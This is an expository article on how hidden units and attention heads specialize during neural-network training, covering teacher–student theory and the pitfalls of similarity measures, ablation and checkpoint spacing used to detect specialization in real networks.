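# Measuring unit and attention-head specialization in trained neural networks

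## Hidden-unit specialization in the teacher–student model

An artificial neural network computes its output using many simple parts called units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the sum. Hidden units are those between the input and the output. Training changes the weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, computes which change in the weights would lower the loss fastest on one example or a small batch, moves the weights a small step in that direction, and repeats the process with the next example or batch. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

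The hidden units in a layer are interchangeable at the start of training. Swapping two of them, together with all their weights, does not change the function the network computes. This property is called permutation symmetry. If the units end up doing different jobs, training must have broken that symmetry. Specialization is the state in which different units align with different useful features of the task. Differentiation is the broader term for any growth in difference between units, useful or not.

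In the 1990s, physicists worked out how specialization arises in one small family of networks. At first the units all learn the same thing and the loss stalls. Then, fairly suddenly, they begin to learn different parts of the target, and the loss falls again. The calculation is exact in the limit of very large inputs, but it assumes artificial data and a fully known target. Whether networks trained on real data go through the same sequence is an empirical question, and stating it precisely requires knowing what the theory measures.

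### Student, teacher and overlaps

In a teacher–student model, a student network trains on random inputs labeled by a teacher network with fixed weights. Because researchers know the teacher's weights, they can check which student unit has learned to match which teacher unit, as well as whether the student labels inputs correctly.

In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla solved this model for the soft committee machine, a two-layer network whose output is the sum of its hidden units' outputs. An input $\xi$ consists of $N$ independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. The student has $K$ hidden units with weight vectors $J_1,\dots,J_K$, and the teacher has $M$ hidden units with weight vectors $B_1,\dots,B_M$. Student unit $i$ outputs $g(x_i)$, where $x_i = J_i\cdot\xi$ and $g(x)=\mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt2)$ is an S-shaped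 curve running from −1 to 1. Teacher unit $n$ outputs $g(y_n)$, where $y_n = B_n\cdot\xi$. The loss on one example is half the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, and the generalization error $\epsilon_g$ is the average of this loss over all possible inputs.

An overlap is an inner product between two of these weight vectors:

- $R_{in} = J_i\cdot B_n$, between a student unit and a teacher unit;
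- $Q_{ik} = J_i\cdot J_k$, between two student units (or, for $i=k$, the squared length of one);
- $T_{nm} = B_n\cdot B_m$, between two teacher units, which never changes.

(Many papers give the vectors a length of $\sqrt N$ and divide the inner product by $N$, which comes to the same thing.)

The error depends on these numbers and on nothing else about the weights. To see why, note that the input enters the loss only through the sums $x_i$ and $y_n$. Each of them adds up a great many independent random terms, so for large $N$ they follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and the covariances fix such a distribution completely. The covariance of $x_i$ and $x_k$ is $Q_{ik}$, that of $x_i$ and $y_n$ is $R_{in}$, and that of $y_n$ and $y_m$ is $T_{nm}$. Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, write out this covariance matrix and carry out the average over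 it. For error-function units the result is

$$\epsilon_g=\frac1\pi\Big\{\sum_{i,k}\arcsin\frac{Q_{ik}}{\sqrt{1+Q_{ii}}\sqrt{1+Q_{kk}}}+\sum_{n,m}\arcsin\frac{T_{nm}}{\sqrt{1+T_{nn}}\sqrt{1+T_{mm}}}-2\sum_{i,n}\arcsin\frac{R_{in}}{\sqrt{1+Q_{ii}}\sqrt{1+T_{nn}}}\Big\}.$$

Two students with the same $Q$ and $R$ therefore have the same error, even if thousands of their weights differ. Physicists use the term order parameters for a few numbers that summarize a large system in this way.

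After each training example, gradient descent adds $(\eta/N)\,\delta_i\,\xi$ to the vector $J_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta_i$ is the slope $g'(x_i)$ times the difference between the teacher's output and the student's. For large $N$, the average changes in $R$ and $Q$ again depend only on $R$, $Q$ and $T$, so the overlaps obey a closed set of differential equations in which time is the number of examples divided by $N$.

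The form of $\delta_i$ also explains why the hidden units start by learning the same thing. The difference between the two outputs is the same for every unit, so only the slope $g'(x_i)$ can vary between them. While the weights are small, every unit is in the nearly straight middle part of the curve, where the slopes are almost equal. Every unit therefore gets almost the same update, which moves it toward the sum of the teacher's vectors.

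### Two student units and two teacher units

Suppose $K=M=2$ and the teacher's two vectors are orthogonal unit vectors, so that $T_{11}=T_{22}=1$ and $T_{12}=0$. The teacher's part of the formula is then $2\arcsin\frac12=\pi/3$ for any student.

With all student weights at zero, $Q$ and $R$ vanish and the error is $1/3$.

Now let both student vectors equal $(B_1+B_2)/\sqrt6$. Each student unit overlaps equally with each teacher unit, at $R=1/\sqrt6\approx0.41$, and every entry of $Q$ is $1/3$. Every arcsine that involves the student has the argument $1/4$, because $\frac13\big/\frac43=\frac14$ and $\frac1{\sqrt6}\big/\sqrt{\frac83}=\frac14$. The error is

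$$\epsilon_g=\frac1\pi\Big\{4\arcsin\tfrac14+\tfrac\pi3-8\arcsin\tfrac14\Big\}=\frac13-\frac4\pi\arcsin\tfrac14\approx0.0116.$$

This is the symmetric plateau. Finally, let $J_1=B_1$ and $J_2=B_2$, or the other way round, which is equivalent by permutation symmetry. The three sums then give $\pi/3+\pi/3-2\pi/3=0$, so the error is zero.

| State of the student | Overlap with matched teacher unit | Overlap with the other teacher unit | $Q_{11}=Q_{22}$ | $Q_{12}$ | Error |
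|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3333 |
| Symmetric plateau | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.0116 |
| Specialized | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

More than 96 percent of the initial error disappears before any unit specializes. Two units doing the same job cannot eliminate the rest. At least in this example, the drop that comes with specialization is large relative to the remaining loss but small relative to the drop at the very start of training.

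On the plateau the slope of the error is zero in every direction, so training all but stops. But the plateau is not a minimum. If both student vectors grow or shrink together along their shared direction, the error rises. Suppose instead that unit 1 leans toward $B_1$ and unit 2 toward $B_2$ by an equal amount, so that the matched overlaps become $0.41+r$ and the unmatched ones $0.41-r$. Putting these values into the arcsine formula gives, for small $r$,

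$$\epsilon_g\approx0.0116-0.13\,r^2 .$$

The error falls equally for positive and negative $r$, where negative $r$ means a lean toward the swapped assignment. A point where the error rises in some directions and falls in others is a saddle, and training that approaches it from a side where the error is higher will slow down near it.

The student stays on the plateau for a long time but eventually leaves it. The downhill slope is proportional to $r$, so a small lean grows exponentially. From Saad and Solla's formula for the time constant, the lean in the two-unit case grows by a factor of about 2.7 every $15N/\eta$ examples. For most of that time it has no visible effect on the loss, but once it is large enough to matter, the student units specialize quickly. The random starting weights supply the initial lean, which determines which student unit matches which teacher unit. They also strongly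 affect how long the plateau lasts.

The entries of $R$ separate before those of $Q$. At a lean of $r$, the matched and unmatched entries of $R$ differ by $2r$, while the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of $Q$ differ by only $4r^2$. With $r=0.05$, these differences are 0.1 and 0.01. Saad and Solla found the same order for any number of units when $K=M$, with the split in $R$ starting the escape and the split in $Q$ coming later. This matters for real networks, which have no teacher and hence no $R$, so their units can only be compared with each other. The loss also changes as $r^2$. The theory therefore predicts that the similarity between units and the loss change together, and that the earliest sign of specialization can't be seen without the teacher's weights.

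When Saad and Solla integrated the equations for three student units, three teacher units and a learning rate of 0.1, they saw this whole course: a quick fall onto a plateau, a long wait, then one overlap per student unit climbing to 1 while the others decayed to 0. They also saw an effect that is missing from the two-unit example. On the plateau, the overlaps between different student units had the predicted value of 0.2, but the squared lengths of the student vectors were larger. Each student vector had an extra component at right angles to all the teacher's vectors and typically uncorrelated with the extra components of the other units. These components make the units differ from each other but slightly raise the error, so the units show differentiation without specialization. The theory therefore requires units on the plateau to be alike only in the part of their weights that is relevant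 to the task. A smaller learning rate shrinks the extra component but lengthens the plateau.

The student's hidden units specialize in a single step only when all the teacher's units matter equally. With a graded teacher, whose units differ in importance, Saad and Solla found that the student's units specialize in a series of steps, starting with the most important teacher unit. A student with fewer units than its teacher passes through similar stages but ends with an error above zero.

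### Training time and the number of examples

So far, the specialization transition has been a change over time. The student trains on a stream of fresh examples, using each one once, and at some point its hidden units specialize. In much of the physics literature, the same term refers to a change with the size of the training set. The analysis there describes a typical student once training on a fixed set of $P$ examples has reached equilibrium, and how that typical student changes as $P$ grows. A jump in the curve plotted against $P$ means that slightly more data would have produced a very different network, but it doesn't directly show how suddenly any one network changed during training.

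The equilibrium calculation assigns each set of student weights a probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta P\epsilon_t)$, where $\epsilon_t$ is the average loss on the training set and $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, with low $\beta$ representing noisy training. Specialized students have lower loss, but far more sets of weights are unspecialized. The typical student is therefore unspecialized until there is enough data for the difference in loss to outweigh the difference in numbers. The free energy combines these two effects, and the typical student is found by minimizing it.

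Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr did this calculation for error-function units in the high-temperature limit in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998). They measure the amount of data by $\beta P/(NK)$, which is $\beta$ times the number of examples per student weight. For $K=2$ the transition is continuous. Below 23.7 on this scale, $R=S$, where $R$ is now the matched overlap and $S$ the unmatched one. Above 23.7, $R-S$ grows from zero as the square root of the distance from the critical point. The error curve has a kink at the critical point but no jump.

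For three or more units the transition is discontinuous. With $K=5$, a specialized state appears at 44.3, already well separated from the unspecialized one, and becomes the better of the two at 46.6. The unspecialized state remains a local minimum up to 62.8, so between 46.6 and 62.8 a student can get stuck in the worse state. For large $K$, the specialized state becomes better at about 69, while the unspecialized one persists until $4\pi K$, so the range in which a student can get stuck widens as $K$ grows.

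Specialization can develop differently with two hidden units than with three or more. With two, exchanging $R$ and $S$ only relabels the student units, so the free energy has the same value at $R-S=\Delta$ and at $-\Delta$. Its single minimum at zero can flatten and split into two minima that move apart gradually. With three or more, each student unit has one matched overlap and several unmatched ones, so exchanging the two values is no longer a relabelling and the symmetry is lost. A new minimum can then appear away from the old one while the old one still exists. Two-unit examples simplify the arithmetic but are misleading about how specialization begins in larger networks.

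These results assume student vectors of fixed length and very noisy training. In *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik dropped the noise assumption for very large $K$ and found a discontinuous transition at every temperature. In the noise-free limit, the student goes straight from poor to perfect generalization when the number of examples reaches the number of weights. To test whether the theory applies to ordinary training, they ran stochastic gradient descent on a student with 150 inputs and 10 hidden units, drawing repeatedly from a fixed set of five examples per weight. The runs paused at plateaus, and for small learning rates the pairs of training and generalization error at those plateaus lay close to the curve from the equilibrium theory. The two transitions are therefore related, because the states in which gradient descent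 lingers are, to a fair approximation, those the equilibrium theory describes. As Ahr and colleagues point out, the amount of data at which the jump occurs does not carry over, because it depends on the kind of noise in the training procedure.

*Order parameter based study of Hidden unit specialization in Neural Networks* (Tamboli, 2020), a student report from Groningen, illustrates how specialization during training depends on the amount of data. Tamboli trained students with 100 inputs and two hidden units on fixed training sets. With 1,600 examples, the error plateaued while all student–teacher overlaps were equal. The overlaps between matched units then rose to 1, the others fell to 0, and the error dropped to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. With 200 examples, the student reached a plateau and remained there, with overlaps of roughly 0.5 and 0.2. The simulations are more a demonstration than a test,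 because Tamboli favored specialization from the start by giving each student unit an initial overlap of 0.2 with its own teacher unit.

### Other activation functions and very wide networks

Tamboli's runs just described used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for negative sums and the sum itself for positive ones. It is far more common in current networks than the error function, and it changes the equilibrium result. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, treat a student and a teacher with equally many hidden units, a large number but much smaller than the number of inputs. They find a continuous transition at

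$$\frac{P}{NK}=\frac{2\pi}\beta+\frac{\pi-2}2 ,$$

which falls to about 0.57 examples per weight as the noise goes to zero. In the noisy limit the critical value on Biehl and colleagues' scale is $2\pi\approx6.3$, about one eleventh of the value for large networks of error-function units. Just above the transition $R-S$ again grows as a square root, and the error leaves its plateau value of about 0.09 without a jump.

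Afanah and Rosenow assume a particular symmetric form for the solution and do not test its stability, so a less symmetric solution might change the nature of the transition. A transition does not require ReLU. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) treats generic activation functions, again in networks with many hidden units but far more inputs, and finds that the units align with the teacher's features once the number of examples is large enough relative to the number of weights. Its theory also accurately predicts the generalization error of networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, with or without added noise.

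Practical networks often have more hidden units than the target needs. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) reports that, during training of students at least as wide as their teacher, the height of the plateau stays the same and its length grows in proportion to $K$. In *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, Afanah and Rosenow (2025) study ReLU students at equilibrium, including students with more hidden units than inputs. As long as the teacher is narrow compared with the input, the continuous transition remains at about $2\pi$, even for the widest students. When the teacher's width is a finite fraction of the number of inputs, the transition disappears and the error declines smoothly with more data.

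Other work on wide teachers reaches a different conclusion about that last case. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) considers a student that makes the best possible use of its data. The student recovers only certain combinations of the teacher's weights from few examples, but its units align with the teacher's when it has more. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) predicts this transition for activation functions other than a pure quadratic, with a finite fraction of the units aligning. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen (2026) gives the teacher features of graded strength. The student acquires them one by one as the amount of data grows, much as Saad and Solla's graded teacher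 produced successive escapes over training time.

The disagreement may come from the approximation in Afanah and Rosenow's 2025 calculation. It keeps the student–teacher overlaps only up to their squares, which in effect treats the ReLU as a quadratic function, the one exception just mentioned. Afanah and Rosenow themselves note that when the teacher has as many units as there are inputs, the sum of squared overlaps is the same for a student that matches its teacher unit by unit as for one whose vectors point in random directions. That sum therefore cannot detect specialization, so the missing transition is weak evidence that wide networks fail to specialize.

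### The predicted signature

The prediction about training time is the relevant one for experiments on real networks. It does not depend on whether the equilibrium transition is continuous, and it can be tested on a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Attention heads, the parallel parts of a transformer layer, can take the place of hidden units. The prediction has four parts, and an experiment could contradict any of them.

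1. Before the split the units are alike in role. Some measure of similarity between them lies clearly above its chance baseline, the value it takes for random, untrained or shuffled weights. Units that already do different jobs at this stage, or that resemble each other no more than chance would have it, contradict this.
2. While the units are alike, the loss stays nearly constant. A loss that falls steadily through the whole period contradicts this.
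3. The units then split within a time that is short compared with the plateau. A slow drift apart over the whole of training contradicts this, and so does a similarity that never falls, or that rises.
4. The loss drops at the time of the split. A drop while the units are still alike contradicts this, as does a split that leaves the loss where it was. With a graded task there may be several smaller splits, but then each of them needs a drop of its own.

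## Measuring how alike units and heads are when there is no teacher

Without a teacher, researchers can still compute the overlaps $Q$ between hidden units, but they need a substitute for $R$. They can use the cosine between incoming weights, the correlation between activations, the similarity of attention patterns, the change in loss when they disable a unit, or a score for a role they name in advance.

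$Q$ also becomes ambiguous on real data. It equals the covariance of the sums $x_i$ and $x_k$ only when the inputs are independent with variance one. For inputs with covariance matrix $C$, that covariance is $J_i^\top C J_k$, so two units with similar weights can respond differently, and vice versa.

### Incoming weights

The cosine similarity of units $i$ and $k$ is

$$\cos(J_i,J_k)=\frac{J_i\cdot J_k}{\|J_i\|\,\|J_k\|}=\frac{Q_{ik}}{\sqrt{Q_{ii}\,Q_{kk}}}.$$

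In the two-unit example, it is 1 on the symmetric plateau and 0 after specialization. *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations* (2016) uses it to measure redundancy in convolutional networks, on the reasoning that two units with nearly the same weights produce nearly the same outputs. Each unit in these networks, called a filter or channel, applies one small set of weights at every position in an image.

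Dividing by the lengths is essential for ReLU units. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change exactly. The network computes the same function as before, but the unit's $Q$ with every other unit is ten times larger. The cosine does not change. (For error-function units the sign is arbitrary too, since flipping all incoming and outgoing weights has no effect. A cosine of −1 then also means the same job.)

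In deeper layers this correction is not enough, because the units in the layer below can also change scale. For example, two units that read from the same two ReLU units below, with weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, have a cosine of 0. Shrinking the first lower unit's output by a factor of 3 and tripling the weights that read from it leaves the network's function unchanged, but the weight vectors become $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, with a cosine of 0.8. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its input before taking the cosine removes this effect. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary networks do not appear to allow any tractable similarity measure that is both independent of the choice of data and unchanged by all such symmetries. Their own measure achieves this only for networks that use multiplication in place of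 the usual activation functions.

Whether a cosine is high depends on the number of weights. For random vectors with $n$ independent entries of mean zero, the cosine has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. A filter that covers 3×3 pixels over 64 channels has 576 weights, so the standard deviation is $1/24\approx0.042$. But 64 such filters form 2,016 pairs, and the largest of that many random cosines is typically about 3.4 standard deviations above zero, or 0.14. A filter in the first layer, with 3×3 pixels in three colors, has only 27 weights, so the standard deviation is 0.19 and the largest cosine among 64 random filters is around 0.6.

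These numbers matter when researchers count redundant units with a fixed threshold. *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks* (2019) groups units whose cosines exceed 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, in networks with 1,000 units per layer trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each unit there has at least 784 incoming weights, so chance cosines stay below about 0.2, under all three thresholds. But with a threshold of 0.5, researchers would count some filters as redundant even in the first layer of an untrained convolutional network.

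Trained weights also break the assumptions behind $1/\sqrt n$. If the weights in each filter have a mean half as large as their standard deviation, two otherwise unrelated filters have an expected cosine of $0.25/1.25=0.2$. Subtracting each filter's mean first turns the cosine into a Pearson correlation and removes this offset. Neighboring weights in a trained filter are also often similar, so the filter contains fewer independent numbers and the similarities expected by chance spread more widely.

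Even a well-normalized cosine can miss units that do the same job. Suppose two pixels always have the same brightness, and one unit reads only the first pixel while the other reads only the second. Their outputs are identical even though their weight vectors are orthogonal. The cosine can also be high for units that do different jobs. Two ReLU units with parallel weights but different biases switch on at different thresholds, and a network can combine them to compute a function that neither could compute alone.

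### Activations

The alternative is to run the network on a set of inputs and compare what the units produce. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, define the correlation between units $i$ and $j$ as

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb E\big[(X_i-\mu_i)(X_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j},$$

where $X_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over the data. The division makes $c_{ij}$ independent of the rescaling of ReLU units in any layer. Correlation could miss nonlinear dependence, so Li and colleagues repeated their matching of units between separately trained networks using mutual information, which measures how much one activation tells about the other in any form. The results were much the same. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer did not change.

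Subtracting the means is as important as dividing by the standard deviations. A ReLU output is never negative, so any two ReLU units that are often active have a positive cosine. If the sums $x_i$ and $x_j$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one, then $\mathbb E[X_iX_j]=\frac1{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac1{\sqrt{2\pi}}=\frac1{2\pi}$ and $\mathbb E[X_i^2]=\frac12$. The cosine is $\frac1{2\pi}\big/\frac12=\frac1\pi\approx0.32$ for two units that have nothing to do with each other. With centering it is zero. The same integral for correlated Gaussian sums gives these values:

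| Correlation of the sums $x_i$, $x_j$ | Uncentered cosine of ReLU outputs | Centered correlation of ReLU outputs |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.47 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Centering does not remove the similarity that comes from the data. For example, suppose 100 pixels each have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. If one unit sums the first 50 pixels and another sums the remaining 50, their weight vectors are orthogonal. But the covariance of the two sums is $50\cdot50\cdot0.1=250$, and each has variance $50+50\cdot49\cdot0.1=295$, so their correlation is $250/295\approx0.85$. Pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, and so are the outputs of lower layers, so even untrained units can respond alike. The right chance baseline for activations is therefore the untrained network on the same inputs. Values above this baseline suggest that training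 made the units more alike. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since with 10,000 independent inputs the correlation between unrelated units has a standard deviation of about 0.01.

In *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, Truong and Hasson (2025) give experimental evidence that weight similarity and activation similarity are different properties. They arranged 121 units of an image classifier in a grid. They trained some networks with a penalty for differences between the incoming weights of neighboring units, and others with a penalty for low correlation between neighbors' activations. The weight penalty raised the average activation correlation between neighbors more than the activation penalty did. Under the activation penalty, pair correlations clustered near 0 and near 1, which an average over pairs would not show. With the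 strongest penalty on MNIST, 21 percent of all pairs had a correlation close to 1, compared with 12 percent under the weight penalty.

Activations also depend on which inputs the researcher chooses. Two units' activations can match on every test image but differ on a kind of image that the test set lacks.

### Attention heads

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a vector of length $d$. An attention head computes how much each position $b$ contributes to its output at position $a$. It multiplies the vector $v_a$ by a query matrix $W_Q$ and $v_b$ by a key matrix $W_K$, each with $d_{\text{head}}$ rows and $d$ columns, and takes the inner product of the results as a score. The softmax function turns the scores for all positions $b$ into positive attention weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies each $v_b$ by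 a value matrix $W_V$, averages the results using these weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$ to produce its output at position $a$.

Up to a constant, the score is $v_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K v_b$, so only the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ matters. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_Q$ with $AW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(A^{-1})^\top W_K$ leaves that product unchanged. Comparing two heads' query matrices entry by entry therefore compares partly arbitrary numbers. The same holds for $W_V$ and $W_O$, whose product $W_OW_V$ determines what information the head moves. Comparing the products avoids this problem. In GPT-2 small, a language model with $d=768$ and $d_{\text{head}}=64$, the cosine between two products in unrelated random orientations has mean zero and standard deviation $1/768\approx0.0013$.

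Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, instead compare the subspaces that the heads' weights span. The rows of $W_Q$ span a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space, and multiplying by $A$ does not change that subspace. The projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of the 64 principal angles between two such subspaces. It ranges from 0 to 64 and equals the number of shared dimensions when the subspaces share some axes exactly and are otherwise orthogonal. For random subspaces, its mean is $d_{\text{head}}^2/d\approx5.3$ and its standard deviation is about 0.11. They warn against using this random baseline as a strict significance test, because even the least structured pairs of weight matrices in GPT-2 small have a different spread.

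Their results also show that overlap between heads' weights reveals little about a head's role. They ranked pairs of heads by overlap and checked whether the pairs shared a known role in one language task. A pair with a shared role outranked a pair without one about 81 percent of the time. But pairs with a shared role are rare, and the average precision was only about 5 percent. That was still the best of the five measures they tried.

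Researchers often compare heads by their attention patterns, the tables of attention weights they produce on a text, rather than by their learned weights. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) flatten each table into a vector, compute the cosine similarity between heads, and average it over a fixed set of prompts. A head's mean similarity to the others in its layer then measures how typical it is of that layer. In their models, heads in the middle layers were the most distinct. This method compares where heads read from but not what they move, so two heads with identical patterns can still pass on different information.

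Attention patterns from different heads can be quite similar by chance. *Quantifying Meaning with SCAPE-T* (2026) discounts head similarities below a threshold because attention weights are never negative and all heads receive the same input. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) shows how much the shared input matters by comparing how much attention each token receives in 67 language models. The agreement between one model's profile and the consensus of the other models was 0.87 on the same document and 0.02 on a different one. If profiles from separately trained models are this similar, then finding that two heads have similar patterns on one text is weak evidence that they share a role.

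A related problem is that untrained heads can have similar attention patterns even if their weight matrices are unrelated. When the starting weights are small, all scores are close to zero, so the softmax spreads attention almost evenly and the patterns of any two heads have a cosine near 1. A later fall in the cosine shows that the heads have begun to attend selectively, but not that they had first learned the same thing, which the theory requires.

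In trained models, much of the attention often goes to a single token, usually the first, called the attention sink. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, give an example of three heads that divide their attention between the sink and two other tokens as $p=(0.90,0.08,0.02)$, $q=(0.70,0.24,0.06)$ and $r=(0.90,0.02,0.08)$. With the sink included, $p$ is more similar to $r$ than to $q$, with cosines of 0.996 and 0.969. After the sink is dropped and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one, $p$ and $q$ are identical, while the cosine between $p$ and $r$ is only 0.47. In ten pretrained models, dropping the sink reversed between 17 and 47 percent of judgments about which of two heads was more similar to a third. When every head gives at least 0.8 of its attention to the sink, all the cosines exceed 0.94, however differently the heads divide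 the remainder.

The sink can also distort how a measure appears to change during training. Papamichalis and Ruane tracked the entropy of attention, a measure of how widely it is spread, in the Pythia language models. The sink's growth accounted for 30 percent of the fall in entropy in the 70-million-parameter model and 95 percent in the one-billion-parameter model. While the sink is growing, heads can seem to become more alike even if the rest of their attention is diverging. Reporting the sink's share of attention separately from the heads' similarity on the rest avoids this confusion.

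### Ablation and scores for named roles

None of these similarities measures whether the network needs both units. Ablation tests this more directly by disabling a unit and recording the rise in loss. A small rise suggests that the unit is redundant, but removing a duplicate does not always cause a small rise. In the two-unit student, both units look important both on the symmetric plateau, where they are identical, and in the specialized state. Removing one raises the error by 0.080 on the plateau, from 0.0116 to 0.092, and by 0.167 in the specialized state.

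Removing both units at once distinguishes the two cases. In the specialized state, the error rises by 0.333, exactly twice the rise from one removal, because each unit supplies its own part of the target. On the plateau, it rises by 0.322, four times the rise from one removal. The first removal raises the error comparatively little because the remaining unit still covers some of both parts. Experiments that ablate units only one at a time miss this difference. Bali and colleagues mention that some transformers also contain backup circuits that become active only when the main circuit fails, so ablating a head can make it seem less important than it normally is.

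Similarity of attention patterns is a poor guide to what ablation will do, and heads with similar patterns are evidently not interchangeable as a rule. Papamichalis and Ruane removed the 20 percent of heads whose patterns most resembled another head's. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) rose from 15 to about 2,100 when they included the sink in the comparison and to 64 when they excluded it. Across ten models and three amounts of pruning, removing heads at random did less damage than using the sink-free criterion in 15 of 30 cases.

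A score for a named role comes closest to $R$. The researcher picks a feature that the task plausibly requires and measures how well each unit or head matches it. Two examples are the class selectivity index, which measures how strongly a channel prefers one class of images, and the attachment score, which measures how well a head's attention follows grammatical links. (The refined local learning coefficient, an estimate of a head's complexity, needs no named role.) On a symmetric plateau, all units should have similar, moderate scores. After specialization, a few should score high and the rest low, so the spread of scores between units is more informative than the average.

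Such scores cover only the roles that somebody thought to test, and one label may not fully describe a head or unit. Yamagiwa and colleagues point to a head in GPT-2 small that belongs to one known class but also scores high for a different role. Li and colleagues found that many units in one image network had a close counterpart in another, but the best match for others had a correlation of only about 0.3. They suggest that one network may use six units to represent what another represents with five, in which case the role belongs to the group and no single unit has a one-to-one match.

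### Measures for whole layers

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares whole layers, so it doesn't require matching individual units. It finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the data. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average of the correlations is a common measure of similarity. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) discards directions in which the activations hardly vary before applying CCA. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) replaces the plain average with one that gives more weight to directions accounting for more of the layer's activity. Both papers compare checkpoints with the final network to show when a layer settles.

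CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear transformation of a layer. This makes it useful for comparing networks whose units do not correspond, but it also means that CCA cannot detect the roles of single units. Suppose one layer has two specialized units with activations $z_1$ and $z_2$, and another has units that produce $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$. CCA rates the two layers as identical because they contain the same information, even though each unit in the second layer mixes both features.

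Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, has the same limitation. For two matrices $X$ and $Y$ of centered activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It changes under some linear transformations but not under rotations or uniform scaling, and the mixture of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is a rotation and reflection combined with a uniform scaling. A jump in CCA or CKA between checkpoints shows that the layer has changed. It cannot show that units which were alike have divided the work.

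These measures may still be useful. In one image network, Raghu and colleagues found that 25 directions preserved nearly all the accuracy of a 512-unit layer, while 100 individual units could not match the accuracy of the top 20 directions. If networks spread useful features over several units in this way, searching for specialization one unit at a time may miss distinct features that the layer has learned.

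### Checkpoint spacing and averages

ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, has about 1.28 million training images, so one epoch (a single pass through them) takes about 5,000 steps at a batch size of 256. If researchers save a checkpoint after every epoch, they have none between the untrained network and step 5,000. In the theory, the cosine between units starts near zero because the starting weights are random, rises as the student enters the plateau, and falls at the split. If all of this happens during the first epoch, the cosine is low at both checkpoints and researchers miss the rise and fall.

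Attention heads can change this early. In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) trained translation models in which each head had an adjustable parameter for how narrowly it focused. Many heads first broadened their attention, and after about 1,000 steps some began to narrow it. One of these ended among the most narrowly focused heads. Correia and colleagues evaluated that model only every 10,000 steps, so checkpoints saved at those evaluations would have missed the reversal.

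Saving at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on covers the first 4,096 steps with 13 checkpoints. But the gaps keep doubling, so a split that happens between steps 32,768 and 65,536 could have taken 10 steps or 30,000. Timing later changes requires evenly spaced checkpoints. Tracking accuracy is not a substitute, because a network can keep changing after its accuracy stops improving. When Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, its accuracy on unseen examples jumped from chance to perfect, but the function it computed kept changing until near the end of training, when the loss reached its minimum.

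Averaging over training runs can make a sudden split look gradual, even when the checkpoints are dense. Suppose the similarity collapses within 100 steps in each of ten runs, at times spread evenly between steps 2,000 and 12,000. The average then declines gradually over 10,000 steps. Such a spread is likely, because in Saad and Solla's model the length of the plateau depends strongly on the random starting weights. Plotting each run separately, or aligning the runs by when their loss drops before averaging, keeps the split visible.

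Averaging over units has a similar effect. If one pair among 64 units goes from identical to unrelated, the mean over all 2,016 pairs falls by 0.0005. *Exploiting the Full Capacity of Deep Neural Networks while Avoiding Overfitting* (2020) instead plots a histogram of all pairwise weight correlations for each epoch, which would still show a small group leaving the top of the range. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Correia and colleagues use to measure how much attention differs between the heads in a layer, also reduces the layer to one number. It is the entropy of the heads' average attention minus the average of their entropies, and it can rise by the same amount whether one head moves away from the rest or all of them move slightly apart.

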